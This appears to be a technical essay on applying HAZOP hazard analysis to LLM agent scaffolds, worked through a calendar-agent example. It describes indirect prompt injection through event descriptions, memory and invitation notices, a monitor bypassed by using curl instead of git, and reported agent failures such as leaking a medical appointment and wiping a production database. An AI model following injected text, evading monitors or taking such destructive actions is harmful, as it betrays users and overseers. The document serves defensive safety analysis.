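# LLM agent scaffolds and tool-call graphs as HAZOP nodes

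## How a HAZOP divides a system, and what an LLM agent is made of

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of engineers goes through a design section by section and asks how each section could depart from what its designers intended. The British company ICI developed the method for chemical plants in the early 1960s, and it spread through the process industry after the Flixborough disaster of 1974, which killed 28 people. In a large language model (LLM) agent, a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment, and ordinary software carries them out.

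A HAZOP requires a system designed in parts, each with a purpose. Engineers design the software around a language model this way, so they can run a HAZOP on it. They can't do the same for the model itself, because training produced it and nobody assigned purposes to its parts. Some of an agent's hazards start in the model, and it is an open question how many of them a HAZOP of the software would find.

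### A HAZOP of one fuel line

ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, works through the example of a supply vessel transferring fuel oil to another ship at sea. The fuel flows from a 50 cubic metre tank through a pump with a manual valve on either side, then through a filter and a flexible hose into a 20 cubic metre tank on the receiving ship.

The team treats the stretch between the two tanks as one *node*, a part of the system that it examines on its own. The node has a *design intent*, the written statement of what it should do: transfer fuel from the tanker to the ship's tank using the installed pump. Next to the intent stand the normal conditions, which are ambient temperature, no more than 3 bar above atmospheric pressure at the pump's discharge, and 500 litres a minute. Flow, pressure and temperature are *parameters*, properties of what passes through the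 node. A *guideword* is a short prompt such as "no", "more" or "reverse". The team joins a guideword to a parameter and gets a *deviation*, a departure from the design intent, such as "no flow". It then asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, what already protects against it and what ought to change. The answers go into the *worksheet*, the record of the study. One row from the fuel example, lightly reworded:

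| Deviation | Cause | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Someone has left the manual valve on the pump inlet closed | No fuel transfer; the starved pump may suffer damage and leak into the sea; possible fire if there is an ignition source | Operators' knowledge and training; a local stop button for a leaking or noisy pump | Fit a cut-out that stops the pump on low level or dry running |

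"No flow" has two further causes, which the team handles separately because the remedies differ. The team recommends an operator's checklist for a closed outlet valve, but no action for a blocked line or filter, since the fuel arrives clean. Under "reverse flow", the team finds that siphoning can occur when the operator disconnects the hose, and recommends a non-return valve.

The example also shows that the choice of parameters affects which hazards a HAZOP finds. All of its deviations concern flow, and no row covers an overfilled tank, although the operator measures the tank level by dipping and stops the pump by hand. At 500 litres a minute, the receiving tank goes from empty to full in 40 minutes. Combining "more" with level, or with the duration of pumping, would have produced a row for overfilling. ASEMS offers the sheet as a simple illustration, but a real study can miss a hazard for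 the same reason.

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) give the usual seven guidewords. "No", "more", "less" and "reverse" have their ordinary meanings. "As well as" means that the node does what it should but something extra also happens, such as an impurity in the product. "Part of" means that the node achieves only some of the intent, and "other than" means that something quite different happens. A typical team has five to eight members. The process designer puts up the piping and instrumentation diagram, a detailed drawing of the plant's lines, vessels, valves and controls, and explains the purpose of one line. The leader then takes the team through the guidewords, and the team discusses only that line, the vessels at each end and any equipment between them. After finishing every line in a subsection, the team goes over the whole drawing again with a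 broader list, which includes start-up, shutdown and breakdown. A node in a process plant is thus usually a line between vessels, but it can also be a vessel. The department's sample study of a kerosene distillation unit has separate sheets for the feed line, the column and the condenser.

All of this depends on the drawing. The department puts the accuracy of the information, including diagrams, first among the things that make a HAZOP effective. The drawing shows how the parts connect, but an engineer also drew each line for a reason, and that engineer is normally in the room. The team needs a stated intent because "no flow" is a deviation only where there should be flow.

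To fill in the consequences column, the team must also understand the vessels. In the sample study's row for high flow in the feed line, a faulty controller lets in too much feed. The level in the distillation column rises and its temperature falls. The reboiler makes up the heat until it reaches its capacity, after which the liquid floods an outlet line and the distillation column stops working. The team traced these effects from inlet to outlet using what engineers know about distillation, without having to build the column and test it.

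In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a related method, analysts take each piece of equipment, list the ways it can fail and trace the effects. A HAZOP team starts with a deviation in what passes through the node and then looks for causes. This makes HAZOP easier to apply to a component whose ways of failing nobody can list, which is one reason to try it on a language model. However, HAZOP concentrates on single failures and can miss combinations of events, according to ASEMS.

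### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. By itself it retains nothing between calls, so any information it needs about the task must be in its *context*, the text it receives on that call. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software around the model that builds the context, runs the tools, stores memory and repeats the cycle. A *tool* is a function that the scaffold can run when the model's output calls for it.

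Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The scaffold builds a context from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, any relevant memories and the user's request. The system prompt alone can be long. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memories, used system prompts of roughly 6,200 tokens (word fragments) in a truncated version for Claude and 7,000 for GPT. The model reads the context and returns a request to search the mailbox. At this point the request is only text, and no search has been run. The scaffold parses the text, applies whatever checks its engineers wrote, runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This time the model may request a payment. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer instead of a tool request.

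An agent prompt in *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety risks from agents' memories, specifies the same loop, in which the agent makes one tool call at a time, waits for the result, and then makes another call or answers. The prompt also includes a reminder that the user cannot see the tool calls in progress. An agent set up this way can send a wrong payment before the user who requested it sees any output.

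Memory is text that the scaffold stores and later puts back into the context. *MemGuard* (2026), a system for managing such memories, places a compact block before the current task, with up to five records of useful strategies or tool use, up to two summaries and up to two warnings from past failures. It instructs the model to check whether a memory applies and not to treat it as ground truth. The *MemEvoBench* prompt gives nearly the opposite instruction, describing the memories as coming from trusted domain experts and telling the model to generally follow them unless they clearly conflict with facts, law or basic safety. These are two different written design intents for the same junction.

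Agents also differ in how they write to memory. *Hidden in Memory* covers two arrangements. In one, the model calls a memory-writing tool, so a diagram shows the write as another tool call. In the other, a separate component reads the conversation transcript and decides what to store. The model never requests that write, so the diagram needs another box for the component.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, counts six parts in an agent: the model, a planning and reasoning module, memory, the tool layer, the interface to other agents, and the runtime that connects them all to the outside world. Most of these have code that can be read, but the planning module shares its weights, the numbers set by training, with the model. Chu separates the two because attackers reach them in different ways, and says that the layers are an analytical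 framework and need not correspond to separate computational units. A box marked "planner" on a diagram of an agent may therefore represent a second piece of software or a way of describing what the model does.

### Why the weights supply no drawing

A neural network has a drawing of a sort, in which engineers specify the number of layers, their width and how the output of one feeds the next. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on its training examples. The drawing shows the order of the multiplications but not which part checks that a payment is authorised, because nobody gave any part that job. If the model does make such a check, training produced it, and it may be spread over many layers and mixed up with unrelated work.

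Guidewords are hard to apply to one of those layers because it has no design intent. Its output numbers can be larger or smaller, but "more" in a HAZOP means more than intended, and the engineers who set the layer's width never specified what its output should mean. Researchers can try to infer what parts of a trained network do, and HILLS, a HAZOP-like method for systems with learned components, extends the analysis into the component itself (see *Dividing the model itself into nodes*). But a function inferred after training is a weaker basis for the analysis than one an engineer specified before construction.

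In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap from the perspective of the person who approves a deployment. They consider a fictional robotics company that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write product code, and fill in a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. For the model's internal architecture, they write that the decision-maker understands "its role only" and that the decision depends on the model's results rather than its internals, though they note some doubt about this. The next entry covers behaviours that might emerge from a coding agent, whose failure modes they describe as impossible to enumerate. The decision-maker has a partial understanding of these behaviours, and the decision does depend on it.

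I would not want to defend both entries at once in a HAZOP.

The first lets the analyst treat the model as a closed box. According to the second, nobody can list what the model may output, which is a problem for a HAZOP because it works by making lists. Barrett and colleagues respond by limiting how severe the harm can get, whichever hazard occurs, for instance by fitting the robots with physical safeguards that work regardless of the agent's capabilities.

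### The proposal, and what has been published near it

The proposal is to use the scaffold as the drawing. An *interface* is a point where the scaffold passes data into the model (prompts, retrieved memories and tool results) or out of it (tool calls, memory writes and answers). Each interface becomes a node with its own design intent, as a line does in a plant HAZOP. The model, like a vessel, becomes a single node, the *model node*, which the team does not divide further.

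The comparison works well for lines, such as a payment call. The intent of that call might be to pay the amount on the invoice, once, to the supplier named on it. Applying "more" to the amount gives an overpayment, and applying "other than" to the destination gives a payment to the wrong recipient. People can write these rows and think of safeguards for them without a theory of neural networks.

The difficulty is with the vessel, because text in a context can carry instructions for the model, unlike kerosene entering a column. Chu observes that most agents treat material from the environment, including tool results, as highly trusted even though it comes from the least trusted source in the system. Chu traces indirect prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in what a tool returns) to this treatment. One extra sentence in an email can therefore change what the model does at every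 later interface. The team can't work out that change as it did for the distillation column, but it can run the agent and watch, or assume the worst.

HAZOP's focus on single failures also fits agents badly. Chu points out that harm can come from a combination of actions that the agent was authorized to take individually, so each row of a worksheet may look harmless on its own. The same model also drives every outgoing interface, so a fault in it could show up in the tool calls, the memory writes and the final answer at once. The New South Wales guidelines describe a similar problem in their account of computer HAZOP (CHAZOP), a variant for control systems, where the failure of one input/output card can disable several channels together.

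Searches of arXiv and the web in October 2026 found no HAZOP worksheet for an LLM agent's scaffold. The closest match was a test that Barrett and colleagues designed for their decision-maker but have not run. The decision-maker has 90 minutes, without automated help, to examine the coding agent's deployment using six adapted guidewords: "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". To pass, the decision-maker must find at least two new and credible objections to the safety case. The test treats the deployment as a single object, without nodes or a worksheet, and is meant to assess the decision-maker more than the agent.

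Others have adapted HAZOP to machine learning outside language models. Molloy (2022) adapted it to the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, explained the choice of guidewords, and partially analysed a road vehicle. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* allows for HAZOP on robots and autonomous systems but warns that users may need extra guidance and guidewords. For LLM-powered systems, Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, list HAZOP among more than a hundred strategies for managing risk but do not carry out a HAZOP.

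System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines control actions and feedback instead of deviations at nodes, has been developed further for agents than HAZOP has. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) starts from hazards, such as an agent sending sensitive data to outsiders, and turns each into a constraint on the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to safeguards that fall behind a model's actual capabilities. Static analysis of agents' workflow graphs, which examines the software without running it, is relevant to how the nodes are drawn (see *Drawing the node diagram of an agent*).

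*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) presents a framework closer in spirit to FMEA, which derives risks from the elements of an agentic system and sorts failures by whether the agent, an attacker or a tool caused them. FMEA itself may have been applied to agents more than the searches found, because they covered only the web for that method. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), for example, cites the US military's FMEA procedure.

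Most work that mentions HAZOP and language models together uses the model as the analyst, not as the system being analysed. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a portable water production system, and *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026) does the equivalent for FMEA, starting from architecture diagrams. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of scenarios were semantically valid, and the suggested safeguards leaned heavily towards procedures. Newer models may do better than those in that February 2026 study, but its results give a team little reason to leave an agent's HAZOP worksheet to another model.

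## Drawing the node diagram of an agent

A chemical plant has a piping diagram before anyone builds it, but an agent often has only source code. To run a HAZOP on such an agent, an engineer must first find the interfaces in the code and draw the diagram from them.

### A calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent small enough to draw in full. It resolves scheduling conflicts after each edit to a user's calendar, using three tools. `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes the details of one event, and `send_email` sends an email to an address.

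In their example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease from 12 to 1 pm the next day, which clashes with a one-hour work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and discloses details of the appointment, even though nobody attacked the agent.

Doshi and colleagues' agent has no memory that lasts between runs. Many agents have one, so the version used from here on adds a long-term memory to their design. The agent can store a note there for later runs, such as "Bob prefers afternoons".

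### From the code to nine interfaces

An engineer can work through the code in this order:

1. Find every place where the code calls a model. Calls that build their contexts separately are separate model nodes. The calendar agent has one such call, inside a loop.
2. Trace the context backwards. List every piece of text that the code joins into it, and where each piece comes from.
3. Trace the output forwards. List every function that the scaffold can run because of it, and everything that the scaffold stores or shows to someone.
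4. Beside each tool, write down whose credentials it uses, what data it can reach, and any check or human approval between the model's request and its effect.
5. Mark whatever the code leaves open, such as a list of tools that it loads from a server at start-up.

AgentSecGraph, the analyser in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), treats open points similarly. It records only what a frozen copy of the source code can establish, and leaves conclusions uncertain if they depend on the deployment or a particular run.

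For the calendar agent, the procedure gives four interfaces into the model and five out of it.

| Interface | Direction | What passes through it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | In | Standing instructions and descriptions of the three tools |
| User message | In | The user's requests and answers, and the notice of a calendar edit that starts a run |
| Tool results | In | Events with all their details, confirmations and error messages |
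| Memory read | In | Notes from earlier runs |
| `list_events` call | Out | A request for the user's events |
| `update_event` call | Out | An event and its new details |
| `send_email` call | Out | An address and the text of an email |
| Memory write | Out | A note to keep for later runs |
| Reply to the user | Out | Questions, such as whether to move a meeting, and reports of what the agent did |

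Some of these boundaries are a matter of choice. The results of all three tools share one interface because the same code adds them to the context, but a team could draw a separate interface for each. The tool descriptions could also have their own interface, because they affect which tool the agent chooses. *Defining and Detecting the Defects of the Large Language Model-based Autonomous Agents* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that couldn't use a GitHub tool and chose the wrong one because the developer had left the GitHub tool's name and description empty.

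While drawing the diagram, before applying any guideword, the team can already ask how the agent receives replies to its emails. Doshi and colleagues mention that such an agent may negotiate over email, but none of its three tools reads mail. If Bob answers that 3 pm doesn't suit him, either the agent never sees his answer or it arrives through a tenth interface that is missing from the list of tools.

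### Twenty paths through one context

Text from all four inward interfaces ends up in one context, so any input can affect any output. Doshi and colleagues make this point about tool results. With four inputs and five outputs, there are 4 × 5 = 20 paths through the model node.

The diagram doesn't distinguish these paths by what they carry. To write to Bob, the model needs the title and old time of his meeting, which come from the event list. The title of the medical appointment is in the same list, so it can reach the email by the same path. Removing that path would stop the agent from doing its job.

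Twenty is also the count for a single call to the model. Over several calls, outputs come back as inputs. Suppose an outsider's meeting invitation contains an instruction. In one run, the instruction could enter through the tool results and leave as a memory write. In another run a week later, it could return as a memory read and affect an email. Neither run would need to use an interface in an unusual way.

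Engineers can reduce the number of paths by splitting the context. If a separate model call writes the email and sees only the meeting's title and its old and new times, the event list has no direct path to `send_email`. The diagram then has two model nodes, and the team has to examine what passes between them.

### Extracting the graph automatically

An engineer can draw the calendar agent by hand, but larger programs need diagramming software. Most of this software works on a graph whose vertices are *steps*, such as a model call, a tool, a router that picks the next branch, or a human approval. The *declared tool-call graph* shows which tools each step can call according to the code.

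In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) extract such a graph from Python programs built on any of five agent frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts for agents. Their analyser first recognises 143 framework constructs, such as the marker that registers a function as a tool. It then traces each name back to its definition and connects the parts, including agents that share a memory. In one example, it traces `send_email` in an agent's tool list to a remotely hosted tool set to `require_approval="always"`, so it places an approval between the agent and the tool on the graph. The graph's data connections cover prompts, tool arguments, tool results, memory writes, memory reads and messages between agents. These closely match the calendar agent's interfaces, although none is specifically for the reply to the user.

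The analyser handled 59 of 60 sampled projects and found a median of 17 components and 28 connections. An older tool, Agent-Wiz, found a median of four components and no connections. Across the full set of 5,399 programs, however, the median graph had 208 vertices. Someone would need to merge many of these vertices before a team could examine each node with seven guidewords.

The analyser includes every connection that the code permits, because it cannot predict which ones the model will use. For a HAZOP, including too many lines is better than missing some, because an extra line only takes the team some time, whereas nobody writes the rows for a missing one. The analyser does still miss lines. Wang and colleagues inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but had raised no warning, and found nine with risks that the analyser had missed. The causes included tools that the program attaches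 while running and custom wrappers around commands. Their method also excludes finished products such as Claude Code.

They used the graph to search for paths by which text from a prompt could reach the arguments of a sensitive tool, and found them in 238 programs. The search treats each agent as a single point, so it counts a prompt that reaches the agent as able to reach every sensitive tool the agent can call. The twenty paths depend on the same assumption. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports and accepted 73. Of the 27 they rejected, 25 contained a valid path, but the analyser had overestimated the danger of the tool at the end of it. Some of these tools could only read a database, for example, so people still had to judge the consequences.

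A team also needs a way to check the drawing. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) defines an extraction as correct if the graph contains every step in the program and no others, and an arrow joins two steps exactly when the program allows that transition. Its extractors found all the steps and arrows in 27 small test cases, but they had trouble with human approvals. In the LangGraph framework, they recognise an approval by the word "human" in a step's name, so an approval called `manager_signoff` would appear as a model call, and a step called `human_readable_summary` could appear as an approval that doesn't exist. The second error is worse in a HAZOP because the team would count the nonexistent approval as a safeguard.

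### Fixed workflows and free loops

*A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static workflows, which follow a set order, from dynamic ones, whose course depends on the agent's decisions. The calendar agent's workflow could be either.

If the agent is a *fixed workflow*, its code calls `list_events`, asks the model for a new time, asks the user to approve it, calls `update_event`, and then sends one email to each attendee. The model chooses the time and the wording, and the source code sets the order. If the agent is a *free loop*, the scaffold offers the model all three tools on every turn and runs whichever one it requests. The declared graph is the model with an arrow to each tool and an arrow back. It allows 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 sequences of one to five calls, ignoring differences in arguments. In some of these, the agent emails Bob before it has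 looked at the calendar.

For a free loop, the engineer can still draw the tools, the permissions behind them, and the channels through which text reaches the model or another agent. The drawing can also show any limit on the number of turns. Such a limit is worth looking for because *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that earlier static analyses do not specifically check whether a loop can keep repeating costly actions without an effective limit.

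The diagram can't show the order or exact number of calls, or any code the agent writes for itself, because the model determines these during the run. A tool that runs code appears as one interface, but a program passed through it can do anything its permissions allow. *AgentSight* (2025) gives the example of a monitor that watches only for `git` commands and fails when the agent gets a similar result with `curl` and `bash`. The AgentSight system instead records activity in the operating system, following every process the agent starts and all their descendants. For a tool that runs code, it is useful to draw the sandbox boundary, with the files and network addresses that a program inside it can reach.

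Sub-agents cause a similar difficulty. The engineer can draw a sub-agent as a template, with its own model node and a context partly written by the parent agent, but the diagram cannot show how many the parent will start. Agents can also find ways to communicate that are not on the diagram, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 (see *Checking the worksheet against recorded agent failures*). The diagram is complete only if every effect of the model passes through an interface it shows, a condition called *complete mediation* (see *When a fault inside the model shows as a deviation at an interface*).

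### APSIS and its study of workflow bugs

Treating the scaffold as a designed object assumes that its engineers had intentions definite enough to check. The best evidence for this assumption comes from *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, in which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built APSIS, an analyser that looks for faults in the connections between a workflow's steps without running the workflow.

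One example is a research pipeline with three agents. `research` passes its work to `analyze`, `analyze` passes it to `verify`, and `verify` always passes it back to `analyze`. No arrow leads from this cycle to the end. The framework still compiles the pipeline without an error, because each connection is valid on its own. In a real incident, a run with this kind of runaway loop cost $47,000 when it should have cost less than $50.

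APSIS translates a workflow from its framework into a common representation with four main parts:

- *Steps*, each with a kind: agent, tool, router, loop, human checkpoint, embedded workflow, start or end.
- *Typed edges*, which carry data, pass control, take a branch under a condition, attach a tool to its caller, hand over between agents, or connect an embedded workflow.
- *Shared channels*, which are named slots of state that several steps can write to. Each has a rule, called a reducer, for merging simultaneous writes.
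- *Behavioural labels*, which record facts such as which inputs are mandatory, where a router may send the work, and what role a step has.

The representation also includes how the framework schedules steps. The "behavioural" labels describe the declared behaviour of the software, not what the model does. Suppose two steps run in parallel and both write to a channel called `result`. One write is lost if the reducer keeps only the last value, but both survive if it appends values to a list. The boxes and arrows are the same either way, so an analyst needs to know which reducer is used to see the fault.

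Chen and colleagues collected 861 issue reports from 13 open-source frameworks and classed 783 of them as workflow bugs. About a quarter were visible in the topology alone, meaning in the steps and arrows. The other three quarters depended on declared behaviour. They sorted the bugs into six categories:

- workflows that stall or never stop
- data that the receiving step can't accept
- routes that lead to the wrong step or to none
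- corrupted shared state
- embedded workflows with missing inputs
- steps that exceed their role, or approvals in the wrong order

They then tested APSIS on 135 bugs from six frameworks, each paired with a fix the maintainers had accepted. It flagged 84% of the buggy versions, and 91% of its warnings were correct, which means about 11 false alarms among the 135 fixed versions. The structural patterns alone found half of the bugs, and the behavioural patterns added 46 more. Half is higher than the survey's quarter, possibly because the test set contained a larger share of structural bugs. The frameworks' own validators caught none of the bugs. Three language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4) caught 77% to 88%, but they also flagged about half to two thirds of the fixed versions.

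APSIS found 36 unreported bugs in more than 40 actively used projects. Maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One workflow returned its final revision without passing it to the reviewer, which a HAZOP team would record as "no review".

These results support using the scaffold as a drawing. A bug with an accepted fix is close to a deviation from design intent, since the maintainers agreed that the software should have done something else. A diagram with only boxes and arrows would hide most of the bugs in the survey, so a HAZOP diagram should also show the merge rules, mandatory inputs, roles and approvals.

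The study can't show how much of an agent's risk lies in the wiring. Chen and colleagues excluded reports about model quality, configuration and the environment, and they counted a fault as a workflow bug only if the graph differed between the buggy and fixed versions. The 783 out of 861 is therefore a share of reports sent to framework maintainers, after faults in the model were filtered out. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did not filter out those faults, and its root causes for failed workflows include limited knowledge and answers with the wrong content, as well as loops and faulty dependencies. APSIS would probably flag nothing in a correctly wired calendar agent with a limit on its turns, but the agent could still tell Bob about the appointment.

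Some failures involve both the model and the wiring. Chen and colleagues describe a Cursor coding agent that wiped a company's production database and its backups while trying to fix a configuration error. They attribute this to the workflow, because the agent held a credential with too many privileges and no human had to confirm the deletion. Both are faults in the wiring, but they don't explain why the model chose to delete the database. In a worksheet, that choice would go under causes and the missing confirmation under safeguards. The diagram would have led a team to the remedy but not shown how likely the cause was.

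### Comparing recorded runs with the diagram

A *recorded tool-call graph* shows which steps called which tools in one run, and is drawn from a log of that run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a trace as a sequence of tool calls, each with a name and arguments, followed by the final response. For a HAZOP, the log should also include memory reads and writes.

A chronological log doesn't show which call depended on which. *AgentTrails* (2026) points out that a call may reuse something the agent produced many steps earlier. In the calendar example, the log would read `list_events`, `update_event`, `send_email`. The email's text uses the event list from two calls earlier, and an analyst finds this by matching each call's arguments against earlier results. Matching works when the model copies text, but it can miss a paraphrase.

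The analyst then compares the recorded graph with the declared one. If a call has no interface on the diagram, either the drawing is wrong or the agent has found another route, and the team needs to find out which. If no run has used an interface, the runs provide no evidence about it.

Some differences between runs are intended, so *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) separates choices the developer specified from accidental variation during execution. A missing call can be as important as an extra one. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both received the same prompt and gave the same correct answer, but the agent searched the files in one run and retrieved nothing in the other. Checking only the answers would miss this difference. AgentLTL's method comes from process mining, where analysts compare event logs with the workflow people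 were supposed to follow.

Xavier and colleagues check rules of this kind automatically. One rule requires a human review between one of the agent's email drafts and the next. Their software turns the rule into a small state machine, which can check a log or every path in the declared graph. They wrote 18 workflows and generated ten random traces for each. In one workflow, checking the declared graph found a missing review on a path that none of the ten traces had taken. Recorded runs are therefore a poor substitute for the declared graph, although they can reveal calls that it lacks.

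Neither comparison would catch the leaked appointment. The agent used three known tools in a sensible order, and only the text of the email was wrong. Errors like this may be common. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* starts from the hypothesis that an agent repeats the order of its tools much more reliably than their arguments. If that is right, a team that compares only call names will see similar graphs from run to run while the arguments vary.

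An experiment with an early-stage auditing system supports the same conclusion. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston and colleagues ran the system 220 times on synthetic documents, some with planted errors. A monitor of the system's structure found the same integration gap in every run, but the monitors' output didn't distinguish the documents with planted errors from the clean ones. The researchers attribute this to structural defects masking the errors, and they recommend fixing the structure first. Because the experiment used one system and synthetic data, it can't show whether the errors would have become visible after such a fix.

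### When to redraw

An agent can change every week, and each change affects the diagram differently.

| Change | Effect on the diagram | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Redraw: one more outward interface, and four more paths through the model | Rows for every input that could affect the new call |
| More permissions for an existing tool | Same lines, new note on permissions | The consequences of each deviation at that call |
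| New model | Same lines | Record new runs, since the old ones describe a different model |
| New system prompt | Same lines, unless it comes with a new tool or source of text | The design intents, and new recorded runs |
| New version of the framework | Usually the same lines | Merge rules, scheduling and other labels |

A change of model is easy to overlook because the node diagram stays the same. Ning and colleagues describe a developer who used StarCoder, a model trained for code, in an agent that needed general conversation. The agent called the model repeatedly until it reached its text length limit. The scaffold's interfaces would have been the same with a suitable model.

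Developers can also add new tools without much notice. Doshi and colleagues observe that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, makes it easy to add tools that then interact in unexpected ways. Some frameworks let a program add agents or change the transitions between steps during a run. Xavier and colleagues say engineers must then recheck the graph after each change, unless they lock the workflow's definition while it runs.

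A HAZOP team can't meet for every code edit, but a script could extract the declared graph whenever the code changes, compare it with the version the team reviewed, and trigger a new session if the two differ. Comparing graphs alone would miss a change of model or a reworded prompt, so the drawing should also list the model name and prompt version, and the script should compare those too.

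## Writing intents, parameters and guidewords for each interface

For each of the calendar agent's nine interfaces, the team has to write a design intent, choose parameters and then apply the guidewords.

### What each interface should do

According to IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, a team can write an intent as an input from a source, an activity performed on it, and an output to a destination. For the `send_email` call, the input is a meeting's new time, the activity is writing a notice about it, and the destination is the other attendees.

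Doshi and colleagues wrote two requirements for their agent that are close to design intents. Notification emails should include only an event's essential details (time, location, title and description) and omit private information, such as the user's personal reasons for a change, unless the user authorises it. The agent should also promptly notify all other attendees whenever it updates an event. The table combines these requirements into one intent for the `send_email` call and adds an intent for each of the other kinds of interface.

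| Interface | Design intent |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Give the model its task and limits, and describe the three tools as they actually work |
| Tool results | Supply the user's current events, complete and unaltered, and nothing else |
| `send_email` call | After each change that the calendar accepts, send every other attendee one email with that event's essential details and nothing private |
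| Memory write | Keep lasting facts about scheduling that the user has stated or confirmed |
| Reply to the user | Ask before moving a meeting, and afterwards report what the agent changed and sent |

The remaining four interfaces also need intents. The intent for `update_event` might be to change only the event and the details that the user approved.

IEC observes that most documented intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions. This matters for the calendar agent. Doshi and colleagues make their second requirement precise by specifying that one email to every attendee must directly follow each `update_event` call. If the calendar rejects an update, an agent that obeys this rule literally will tell everyone about a change that never happened. The intent in the table therefore applies only to changes that the calendar accepts.

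### Guidewords for data

According to ASEMS, HAZOP is optimised for process hazards and needs modification for other kinds. Engineers have made such modifications for at least 25 years. The New South Wales guidelines include a computer HAZOP for control systems, in which signals pass through the nodes. The 2001 edition of the IEC standard replaced material with information as the subject of each node in a computer-based system, and the current edition counts data and software as kinds of material. The standard also calls a node a "part". Primatech (2017), a consultancy, explains that IEC introduced this term so that the standard would apply outside the process industries.

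UK Defence Standard 00-58 (2000) covered HAZOP studies of systems containing programmable electronics. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, cites it as evidence that analysts can adapt HAZOP to whatever notation describes a system. Guiochet's adaptation uses diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software. One type of UML diagram shows the messages between a robot and its user in order. Guiochet gives each message five attributes: its order, its timing, its sender and receiver, its arguments, and any condition on sending it. Each guideword then has a fixed meaning for each attribute. "Other than" on the receiver means the message goes to the wrong object, and "as well as" on the arguments means unexpected values are sent with the expected ones. A tool call also has a receiver and arguments, so these meanings need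 little change for an agent.

Five parameters will do for the calendar agent:

- *Content*: what the text or data says.
- *Amount*: how many items pass through, such as emails or events.
- *Destination*: who or what receives them. Everything on an inward interface goes to the model's context, so the useful parameter there is the *source*.
- *Timing*: when something happens by the clock.
- *Order*: when it happens relative to other steps.

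IEC's table and the New South Wales guidelines give the same seven basic guidewords. IEC adds "early" and "late" for clock time, and "before" and "after" for order. It reserves "more" and "less" for quantities, and uses "as well as" and "part of" for changes in kind. Two copies of an email are therefore a "more" deviation in amount, while a private detail in an email is an "as well as" deviation in content.

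### Deviations in what the model reads

The tables below contain sample worksheet rows. The agent has few safeguards as Doshi and colleagues first describe it, so the last column lists some that a team could propose.

| Interface | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Part of" on content: the rule about private details is missing | An engineer shortens the prompt | The model has no instruction to keep appointments out of emails | Second person reviews prompt changes |
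| System prompt | "Other than" on content: a tool's description doesn't match what it does | A developer changes the tool but not the description | The model picks the wrong tool or supplies the wrong details | Test that compares each description with its tool |
| Tool results | "As well as" on content: an event's description contains an instruction | An outsider writes it into an invitation | The model may email someone the user never mentioned | User approves any address not on the event |
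| Tool results | "Part of" on content: some events are missing | `list_events` returns only the first page | The agent moves Bob's meeting onto an event it can't see | Scaffold fetches every page before calling the model |
| Tool results | "Late" on timing: the events are out of date | The user edits the calendar during a run | The agent overwrites the user's edit | Scaffold rereads an event just before changing it |

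The third row is an indirect prompt injection. *ToolSafe* (2026), a study of guardrails for agents' tool calls, gives a calendar example. A user asks for the number of appointments they have on a certain day and a summary of each. One appointment's description contains an instruction to email a particular address. The model reasons that it must send this email before it can summarise the day, and requests `send_email` with that address.

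The guideword "as well as" fits this case closely because the tool returned the events the user asked about with something added. The team needs a member who knows about prompt injection. Otherwise, an odd sentence in an event description looks harmless.

The injection belongs in more than one row because it is a deviation at the tool results and one possible cause of an email to the wrong address at the `send_email` call. A typing error or two contacts with the same name could also cause that email. A check on the address catches all three, while a filter on event descriptions deals only with the injection.

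Instructions can also arrive through more than one interface. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests agents in a simulated Google Calendar against attacks that misuse invitations, event descriptions and scheduling notifications. In the calendar agent, event descriptions arrive with the tool results, but the notice of a calendar edit that starts a run arrives through the same interface as the user's messages. If an outsider's invitation triggers that notice and the scaffold copies the invitation's title into it, the outsider's text reaches the model through the interface meant for the user's requests. This is an "other than" deviation in source, and one remedy is to give the notice its own interface.

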